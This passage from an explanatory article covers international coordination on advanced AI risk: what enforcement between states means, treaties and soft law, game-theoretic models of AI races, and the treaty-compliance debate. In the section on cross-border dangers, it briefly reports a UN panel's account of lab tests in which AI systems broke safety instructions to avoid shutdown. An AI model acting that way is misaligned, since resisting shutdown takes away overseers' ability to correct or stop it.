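# International coordination on advanced AI risk: whether it needs enforcement, and which institutions could set minimal shared rules

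## What enforcement means between states

International coordination on advanced AI risk is the effort by governments to adjust what they do about the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to avoid disasters that none of them wants. Governments already coordinate on matters such as which radio frequencies ships use. AI is harder because a government may gain money or military strength by holding back less than its rivals do, and no authority stands above governments to stop it. This is why people disagree about whether coordination needs enforcement, which means any consequence arranged to make breaking a rule less attractive than keeping it. Coercion is narrower and means getting someone to act by force or by threatening to make them worse off. An agreement can have enforcement without coercion, and much of the subject concerns how much such agreements can achieve.

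### Dangers that cross borders

One danger is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by forty scientists, found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It cites laboratory tests in which systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Another danger is misuse. The report warns that AI may help untrained people carry out cyberattacks or do harm with biotechnology. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. Racing between rivals makes both dangers worse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between safety measures and speed that becomes harder for a government when it believes other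 countries are taking less care.

Caution in one country does little to reduce these risks, because an AI system can cause harm far from where it was built. Most countries could take every precaution and change almost nothing about how these systems are built, since the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the United Nations panel.

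Even a leading country's caution helps only until others catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else might catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China paused together. These are rough guesses by people who want a worldwide halt, but different guesses would change the length of the delay without undermining the argument.

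Rules about AI need not all be international. Bengio and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of coordination. It limits what a country can decide for itself and leaves less room to try different rules, and negotiations can take a long time when governments want different things.

### Treaties, regimes and soft law

A government that breaks an international rule can expect much less enforcement than a company that breaks the law at home, which can face a regulator, then a court, and finally the police. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court, can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can block a decision. Two of those members are the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models. The UN's newer AI bodies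 cannot compel anyone to act. According to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), their first scheduled chance to gain more power is a review in 2027 or 2028. When President Trump rejected global AI regulation in November 2026 (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), he did not need anyone's permission.

International law rests mostly on consent, and its main instrument is the treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the basic rules for treaties, defines one as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A treaty in force binds its parties, who must carry it out in good faith. It creates no duties for a state that has not consented, unless the rule has also become custom, meaning a practice that states generally accept as law.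 Parties can often leave. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A government that expects a heavy penalty for cheating may prefer to withdraw before breaking the rules.

A regime is larger than a treaty because it includes all the rules, procedures and bodies through which states manage one issue. The nuclear regime includes the non-proliferation treaty, which has 191 members; the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites; and the understandings among exporting countries about what they will sell.

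Soft law covers declarations, codes and standards that carry no binding legal duty. In 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping reached understandings on an AI safety channel, according to CBS News, and on human control of military AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). These look closer to soft law than to a treaty. Most existing arrangements for AI are similarly mild. Chatham House, a London policy institute, finds that most current efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint.

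Whether a rule is legally binding is a separate question from whether breaking it has consequences. A treaty can bind its members without containing any penalty, and a voluntary standard can be widely followed if companies that ignore it lose customers. The literature review *International AI Institutions* makes a weaker claim, that soft norms are vaguer and harder to enforce than hard law but states still adopt them.

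### A ladder of consequences

A state that breaks a rule it has accepted may face, from mildest to harshest, loss of reputation, matching non-compliance by other states, loss of shared benefits, economic sanctions, sabotage or military force. All of these consequences depend on somebody noticing the breach. Verification is how breaches are detected, and it means checking by inspection, measurement or intelligence whether parties do what they agreed to.

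When a state loses reputation by breaking an agreement, others trust it less the next time. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited it. The United States stayed in the treaty but announced that it would conclude no new strategic arms agreement while the breach continued. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and promised to take the radar down. Loss of reputation hardly counts as enforcement unless the parties plan for it, for instance by giving inspectors the right to publish what they find.

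Under matching non-compliance, when one party breaks a rule, the others stop keeping it too. In February 2019 the United States suspended its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of having deployed a banned one. Russia suspended the treaty a day later, and by August it had ended. The Vienna Convention permits this response to a material breach, which means a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty with many members, a single party may normally suspend its own duties towards everyone only if the breach radically changes the position of every party. A treaty limiting dangerous AI development could well meet that condition, because one state's secret project would change the risks for all the others.

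*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an AI agreement that would rely on the threat of retaliation. States would add devices to their AI chips to show that they were following the rules. The devices would not punish violations, but each government would know that if it cheated, the others would retaliate by other means, probably including an end to their own compliance. However, retaliating would also hurt the state that did it. A government that fears a runaway AI system has little reason to start building one because its neighbour did, and the neighbour may guess this.

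One form of enforcement is to withdraw benefits that a state received as a member of an agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the example of a state that violates the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology, including foreign fuel and parts for its power stations. Economic sanctions go further by restricting trade unrelated to the agreement. In 2017 the Security Council banned North Korean exports of coal, seafood and textiles in response to missile and nuclear tests that it had already forbidden. The ban was meant to make the tests expensive by cutting North Korea's export income.

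Sabotage does physical or digital damage without open attack. Around 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Researchers and journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Secrecy makes sabotage an odd penalty, because the target may not know who attacked or which rule the attacker was enforcing.

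Enforcement can also mean military force. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel believed would serve a weapons programme. Iraq belonged to the non-proliferation treaty, and inspectors had not established a breach. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Israel had acted alone on its own suspicion instead of using the nuclear regime's collective procedure, which runs from the inspectors' reports to the Council.

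People usually start to use the word "coercion" at economic sanctions, and almost everyone applies it to sabotage or bombing. This is because sanctions leave a state worse off than it would have been with no agreement at all. A state that loses its reputation, or whose partners stop keeping their side of a bargain, is roughly as well off as it would have been without the agreement.

Whether losing shared benefits counts as enforcement is disputed. Imagine a group of states that supplies advanced chips only to members who follow its safety rules. If a member cheats a month after receiving its first chips, being cut off only returns it to where it started. The same cutoff would feel much more like a threat to a country whose hospitals and banks have come to depend on the chips.

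Treaty law sets a higher threshold for coercion. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. This rule does not mention economic pressure, which the states at the drafting conference condemned only in a separate declaration. The rule also deals with how a state came to sign. Pressuring an outsider to join differs from punishing a member that cheats, because the outsider has broken no promise.

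### Coercion between states and coercion at home

Governments also coerce companies and people inside their own borders, and almost any AI agreement would rely on that, even one with no penalties between states. Chatham House observes that private corporations, more than states, increasingly control access to the most capable models and the computing power behind them. A government that promises to limit the training of such models is therefore promising to make its companies obey, through licences, fines or ultimately prison. Under the Vienna Convention, it cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty.

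UN Secretary-General António Guterres was referring to this domestic side of enforcement when he told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that accountability must reach the companies that build these systems. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) records his comparison with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. In all three fields, national regulators do most of the day-to-day enforcement, mostly against firms.

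Many disputes about enforcement are confused because one side is thinking of governments and the other of companies. A critic who says that nobody can enforce an AI treaty often means that nobody can punish the United States or China. A supporter who replies that enforcement is routine may be picturing an inspector who fines a laboratory, and both can be right. Governments might also join an agreement voluntarily and then jail a researcher for running a forbidden experiment. Anyone who objects to coercion on principle therefore has to say whether they object to coercing governments or to governments coercing people and companies.

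Some measures enforce domestic law but also affect other states. *International AI Institutions* lists export controls on the AI chip supply chain among the ways a state can shape AI abroad without an international agreement. Legally, the exporting government coerces only companies subject to its own law. But the foreign buyer still can't get the chips, and its government will probably call that coercion.

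### Three positions

Some writers hold that an AI agreement must be backed by force. They argue that if a single project could cause an irreversible catastrophe, penalties afterwards would be useless, so other states must be able to stop the project before it finishes. Scher and colleagues take this view in proposing a ban on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks). Their proposal provides for sanctions and, if needed, disruption of forbidden development. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

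Some people take a middle position, supporting penalties but rejecting force. They agree that promises alone will fail where states can gain by cheating, and they would respond to a breach by cutting off access to chips, trade or shared research. A state can recover from such losses, so a false accusation does less harm, and nuclear-armed rivals do not threaten each other's data centres. But this approach would not stop a government that is willing to accept the losses.

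Others would base coordination on consent alone. They argue that states would keep the rules because they understood the danger and had helped write them, while threats would drive work into secrecy and keep wary governments away. Some useful measures need no threat. In Barbados in November 2026, Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The view also has some historical support. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites arms control as evidence that extreme shared risks can lead even rival powers to cooperate. It adds that states may still refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same, so consent without verification looks fragile.

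For now, coordination also depends mostly on states' consent. Chatham House judges binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI close to impossible today, though it thinks a crisis could change that quickly. But it warns that if the world waits for voluntary restraint, rules will come too late, if at all.

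## When states would keep an agreement without being forced

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it without an outside enforcer, given what the others will do. Whether an AI agreement could work this way depends on what a state would gain by breaking it and what would happen afterwards. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work this out. Nobody knows the true size of these gains and consequences for AI, but hypothetical numbers can show what a government would have to believe for an agreement to hold.

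### The temptation to race

Suppose two states, A and B, can each hold back on dangerous AI development or race ahead. In each cell, the first number is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't solve it, because a state that believes its rival's promise gains 2 by breaking its own.

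### Retaliation and the time it takes to notice

States deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish cheating. Suppose the two states play this game every year, and each holds back until the other races, then races forever. This strategy is called a grim trigger. Let w be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. If w = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 now.

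A state that always holds back gets 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A state that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later year, which adds up to 5 + w/(1 − w). Holding back is at least as good when

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A government that cares at least half as much about next year as about this year will keep the agreement, provided it expects the other side to do the same.

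This assumes that the other side notices cheating at once. If cheating goes unnoticed for four years, the cheater collects 5 four times before its payoff drops to 1. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − w⁴) + w⁴, so w⁴ must be at least 0.5 and w at least 0.84. If cheating goes unnoticed for ten years, w must be at least 0.93. Harstad (2024), reviewing the economics of climate agreements in *On International Cooperation*, gives this delay as a reason why getting members to comply can be harder than getting them to join, since a cheater can expect the others to keep their promises until they observe the breach.

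Retaliation cannot deter cheating if one undetected year can decide the contest. Suppose the cheater gains a permanent lead, so that it gets 5 in every later year and its rival can never push it down to 1. Cheating is then worth 5/(1 − w) and restraint 3/(1 − w), so cheating is worth more at any value of w, however patient the state is.

In a less extreme case, one undetected year has some chance q of deciding the contest. The weight w must then be at least 0.5/(1 − q), which is 0.67 if q is 25%. If q is 50%, w would have to be 1, which means caring about the distant future exactly as much as the present. So a 50% chance that a secret project would win is enough to make retaliation useless.

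Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives reasons to think q is small. It argues that AI development has no clear finish line and that competitors can copy what a leader builds. America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and the paper reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. That comparison would not include a secret project, though, which might use its lead to move even faster.

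### How large a penalty has to be

States could also agree on a penalty in advance. Cheating doesn't pay if

gain from cheating ≤ probability of detection × penalty.

Suppose a government expects a secret training run to be worth $10 billion and thinks inspectors have a 25% chance of finding it. To deter the run, the penalty must be at least $40 billion. If better inspection raises the chance to 80%, a penalty of $12.5 billion is enough.

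False accusations raise the penalty needed to deter cheating. If inspectors also wrongly accuse an honest member 5% of the time, cheating raises the chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty has to rise from $40 billion to $50 billion. An honest member would then expect to lose $2.5 billion to false accusations, and would join only if membership was worth more than that. Very large penalties can therefore discourage honest states from joining, while more accurate inspection makes it easier both to join and to comply.

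The formula also assumes that someone can still impose the penalty after the cheating succeeds. A state that expects a secret project to make it too powerful for its rivals to punish would treat the penalty as close to zero.

### Why broad agreements tend to be shallow

With more than two states, the threat to retaliate becomes less believable. If one member of a large group cheats, the others can punish it by abandoning the agreement, but they would lose everything they gain from cooperating with each other. They would do better to forgive the cheat and carry on, and the cheat can foresee this.

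The economist Scott Barrett built his theory of environmental agreements around this problem. In Barrett (1998), *A Theory of International Cooperation*, a treaty is self-enforcing only if no member wants to leave and the members would carry out the punishment rather than renegotiate. In one of his examples with five states, each state that cooperates gives up 4 units and provides a benefit of 3 units to every state, including itself. If all five cooperated, each would get 15 − 4 = 11 units.

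Only two states would sign. Each of them gets 6 − 4 = 2, while the three outsiders each get 6 for doing nothing. A third state would get 9 − 4 = 5 if it joined, so it stays out. Neither member leaves, because the other would then stop cooperating too, and both would get 0.

Barrett also gives an example in which 150 states would all cooperate. Each state's cooperation costs it 149 and gives every state a benefit of 1. If one state left, the remaining 149 would only break even, so their threat to stop cooperating is believable and nobody leaves. But full cooperation leaves each state with a gain of just 1. Barrett's main finding is that all the world's countries can keep a treaty of this kind only when they have little to gain from it.

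Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises his prediction as a choice between agreements that are "broad but shallow" and ones that are "deep but narrow". A deep agreement can have very few members. According to Harstad, at most three countries take part in one standard version of the model.

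A shallow agreement may still be the better choice. *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett, 2002) shows that, under a slightly weaker assumption about how rational states are, countries will often do better with a modest treaty that everyone joins than with a demanding one that most avoid. However, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty must simultaneously attract members, make them comply and require large changes. A treaty that does only one or two of these is easy to design.

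The most encouraging result for AI is that two patient states can always sustain full cooperation in Barrett's model. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore avoid the difficulty of getting many states to cooperate, until a third state caught up. A country that ignored an AI treaty might cause the whole disaster by itself, whereas one that ignores a climate treaty adds only its own share of the damage.

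### When racing endangers the racer

So far the only reason to hold back has been fear of what other states will do. Many people worried about advanced AI think a race could also destroy the winner. Suppose that if any state races, a catastrophe occurs with probability p and leaves every state with a payoff of −10 instead of its usual one.

A state that races against a restrained rival now expects 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p. If both hold back, there is no catastrophe and each gets 3. Racing is therefore worse than holding back when 5 − 15p is less than 3, or when p is above 2/15 (about 13%).

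Above that level the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. Even a state that fears catastrophe does better by racing if its rival is going to race anyway, because the danger exists whatever it does. It expects 1 − 11p if it joins the race and −10p if it holds back, a difference of 1 − p. So mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

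When p is 20%, holding back is worth 3 to a state if its rival also holds back and −2 if the rival races. Racing is worth 2 against a restrained rival and −1.2 against a racing one. If x is the state's confidence that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 3x − 2(1 − x) = 5x − 2 on average, and racing is worth 2x − 1.2(1 − x) = 3.2x − 1.2. Holding back is therefore the better choice when x is above 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. The required confidence rises to 77% if p is 15% and falls to 22% if p is 30%.

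In this situation, a treaty only has to give each government enough reason to believe that the other is holding back, and doesn't have to penalize cheating. Even below the 13% threshold, danger reduces the gain from cheating. At p = 0.1, the gain falls from 2 to 0.5, so a much smaller penalty would remove it.

These results assume that p is the same whether one state races or both do, which may be wrong. Suppose the risk is 20% with one racer but more than about 27% with two, perhaps because competition makes both careless. A state would then do better to hold back even if its rival was certain to race. Suppose instead that a lone racer could be careful and faced a risk of only 10%, while two racers faced more than about 18%. Each state would want to be the only one racing. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, and an agreement to hold back would again need enforcement.

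### Nobody knows where the danger begins

In the two-state game, each state has only two choices, but real governments decide how far to go, and each extra step may look safe. Whether they would keep an agreement without being forced depends partly on whether they know where the danger starts. Barrett (2013) studied this for climate change in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. He found that if states know exactly how much pollution would trigger a catastrophe, and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, they need only coordinate to stay below that amount. The threat of catastrophe deters each state from polluting more, so "nature herself enforces" the agreement.

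He illustrates this with a game for six players who have €40 each. Together they must pay €120, or each will probably lose whatever they have left. Under a treaty, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one player leaves the treaty, the best plan for the other five is to pay €84 between them, which is just enough to make it worthwhile for the sixth to pay the remaining €36. That player then keeps only €4 instead of €20, so leaving is a mistake even though no one has threatened a punishment.

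If the trigger point is uncertain, this stops working. One state's extra effort only lowers everyone's risk slightly, while that state bears the full burden. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested the idea on 500 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten (*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, 2014). Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing 10 cents each and ten more costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to everyone in the group, but if the group contributed too few, each player lost €15.

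Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only a range, from which a computer would pick the number at random afterwards. Before contributing, the players proposed a target for the group and made pledges, which they were free to break.

The theory predicts a sharp dividing line at a range of about 15.8 chips (15/0.95), where buying one more chip breaks even. A €1 chip returns 5 cents to its buyer, so its net cost is 95 cents. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only 75 cents, less than its net cost.

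| Chips needed | Groups out of ten that were sure to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that fell short of certainty still had at least a 30% chance of escaping disaster. With the three wider ranges, all but one group were sure to fail, and that group, in the widest range, reduced its chance of disaster by 7%. Players with the wider ranges also broke their pledges more often, although they came from the same student population and had made their pledges in the same way.

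The result fits the theory closely and is discouraging for AI, though students playing once for a few euros are a weak guide to what governments would do. Researchers disagree widely about which capabilities would make a system uncontrollable, so the range of possible thresholds is probably very wide. Narrowing it might not help until it is quite small, since groups facing a range of 20 chips failed just as groups facing a range of 100 did. Even if a treaty set an exact limit, governments would know that going slightly past it probably wouldn't cause disaster.

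Uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be seems to do less harm to cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg report that, in earlier work, it did not change cooperation. This suggests that tests showing which AI capabilities are dangerous could help an agreement more than better estimates of the damage would.

### Cutting corners on safety

Developers in a race also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

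A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e × s, so the expected gain is ε × e × s/μ. But if there are n teams, the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n). If this value exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions.

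With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the safety level is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If two teams dislike each other half as much, so that e = 0.5, the chance falls to zero. This is an argument for treaties that merge projects or share the benefits, which would lower e without any penalties.

In the model, if the two teams with e = 1 can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. This is weaker evidence against inspections than it appears, because each team in the model chooses only once and so can't use what it learns to respond to cheating.

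Rivals behave differently when they can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that constantly adjust how fast they develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can hold development to the pace of safety research, and racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, as in an assurance game. In one example from this range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too, but that is enough to make it race.

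Secrecy matters most when risk is in the middle range. If each firm can hide its progress for a fixed time, restraint in that range lasts only if that time is short. At high risk, restraint can last however long firms can hide their progress, because a firm that secretly got ahead would endanger itself, but a race remains possible. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms give up less by waiting for it. The model is about companies seeking profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China.

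### Which game AI resembles

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American policy institute, describe the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a prisoner's dilemma. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a single-round game between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each state's best choice is to sabotage the other.

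Others think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for an AI race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also makes a race extremely dangerous. A rival might go to war to prevent that advantage, and the winner might lose control of the superintelligence. If states care most about survival, their problem is a lack of trust, as in an assurance game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also rejects the model for AI, though it accepts it for nuclear arms races. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

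Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when each description is right. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. They base this figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Which description is right depends mostly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

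When two equally capable states compete for a winner-takes-all prize and there is little doubt about what it takes to win, the formulas give two turning points. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced, because a state that pauses still has some chance of finishing first safely. If losing the race does a state 30% less harm, the first turning point falls to about 0.8. When one state is far ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

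*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If the winner takes almost everything, the size of the shared risk has no effect on whether a state delays, and there is a "suicide region" where states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. This can happen in the two-state game because a state that is sure its rival will race faces the catastrophe either way, so it might as well compete for the prize. According to the paper, verification could also slow the race at first but become destabilising near the end, when a state might suddenly dash for the finish.

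So part of the disagreement is about how much a state loses if its rival wins, and whether it can ever expect the rival to hold back. The best choice also depends on how large the prize and the disaster are. In the two-state game, when racing alone is worth 5 and a catastrophe −10, racing against a restrained rival stops being the better choice once the risk exceeds 13%. That threshold falls to 2% if a catastrophe is worth −100, and rises to 57% if a catastrophe is still worth −10 but racing alone is worth 20. Two advisers who agree on the probability of disaster could therefore recommend opposite policies because they value the outcomes differently.

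Governments act on what they believe about these numbers. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is rising, citing polls, open letters and the 2023 declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in England. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but that evidence is weaker now because Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Governments can also disagree about the risk. Suppose one puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 20%. The first expects a payoff of 4.25 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so it races. The second would have held back with a partner it trusted, but if it knows what the first believes, it will race too. More promises from the second government wouldn't change this, but evidence that raised the first government's estimate above 13% might.

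## What the record of treaties shows about enforcement

Game theory can show when a state would keep an agreement, but its payoffs are invented. Treaties offer real evidence, and scholars of international relations have disagreed about what it means since the early 1990s. Some think states usually intend to keep their promises and break them mostly by accident, so helping them comply works better than punishing them. Others think states keep their promises because they rarely promise anything difficult.

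### The case for help over punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that governments normally obey treaties. Officials can't recalculate the costs and benefits of a rule each time it applies, so they follow it. The treaty usually suits the government fairly well anyway, because many agencies and interest groups have spent years shaping it. Governments also feel some duty to obey the law, as the care they take over what they sign suggests.

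On this view, most breaches have innocent causes, such as ambiguous rules. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty after the Second World War, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers complained about Japanese imports, the Nixon administration set no quota, but Japanese producers made a nominally voluntary commitment to sell less. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the rule.

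Some states fail to comply with treaties because they lack the means. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to report. A government may also need years to change what its industries do, and that delay can look like cheating.

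If these are the usual causes, then money, technical advice and clearer rules should help more than sanctions, which are expensive and hard to organise. A treaty can also survive some cheating. Chayes and Chayes compare this to American highways, where most communities accept that drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty stayed in force after the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

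Chayes and Chayes think nobody can measure the general level of compliance with treaties. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how a statistician should count that. They find it useful to assume that states tend to comply when working out how to improve treaties. The paper treats this as an assumption, though readers often take it as evidence that states mostly comply.

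They also concede, importantly for AI, that states will tolerate fewer breaches where they depend heavily on each other's restraint, as they do in national security. In the 1970s, it took American pressure, not just technical advice, to make South Korea and Taiwan give up plans for plants that could have extracted plutonium for bombs.

### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments may sign only treaties that they expect to keep. They illustrated this with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals by 75% has done any harm. She finds no more mistakes at concerts than in a district that kept its rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

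On this view, the important feature of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The paper illustrates this with two states that each charge 100% tariffs. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if cheating leads to two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern is the same as in the repeated games above.

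Several famous treaties look shallow. The first Soviet–American agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly what each side already had or was building. The second, in 1979, left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. In trade, the rules did become more demanding, and the penalties became stronger too. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), an accused country could block a ruling against it. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose procedures replaced GATT's in 1995, made permission to retaliate almost automatic.

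Both sides of the enforcement debate cite the rules on oil tankers as support. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were often many times the limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive, yet compliance was almost perfect. Inspectors could easily check a ship's tanks but could not monitor discharges across the whole ocean. Ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule probably needed both easy inspection and the threat of detention to work. For AI, this favours rules about equipment and buildings that inspectors can see over rules about conduct that leaves little trace.

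The argument of Downs and colleagues also has weaknesses. Around the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range missiles and later to cut strategic warheads by about 40%. Neither treaty included penalties. Downs and colleagues suggest that these cuts were shallower than they look because the Soviet political system was disappearing. That is plausible for the strategic treaty of 1991 but less so for the missile treaty of 1987. And if every apparently deep treaty without penalties is reinterpreted as shallow, no evidence could count against the theory.

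The paper cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as evidence that states cheat deliberately, because the United States, Japan and Italy all built ships larger than the agreed size. However, the paper's most dramatic example, the giant battleship *Yamato*, didn't violate the treaty. Japan began building it in 1937, after its treaty obligations had ended.

Downs and colleagues also accept that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They still emphasise penalties because governments know how to add them to a treaty but know little about how to change another country's beliefs.

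Later work on environmental agreements gives the other camp some support. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, reviewed 147 articles from one journal and concluded that success depends on careful implementation, credible leaders and room to adapt, and that governments need tools besides rules. Young was one of the scholars Downs and colleagues had criticised 26 years earlier. The review draws on many cases but does not test whether good management would be enough when a state could gain a lot by cheating.

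### Whether treaties change states or sort them

The orchestra story is about which treaties governments write, but a similar problem arises from which governments join them. Suppose that, out of 100 states, 50 would obey a rule without a treaty and 50 would not. If 45 of the obedient states and 5 of the others sign a treaty containing that rule, 90% of members obey it and only 10% of outsiders do. The treaty looks very effective even though it has not changed any state's behavior.

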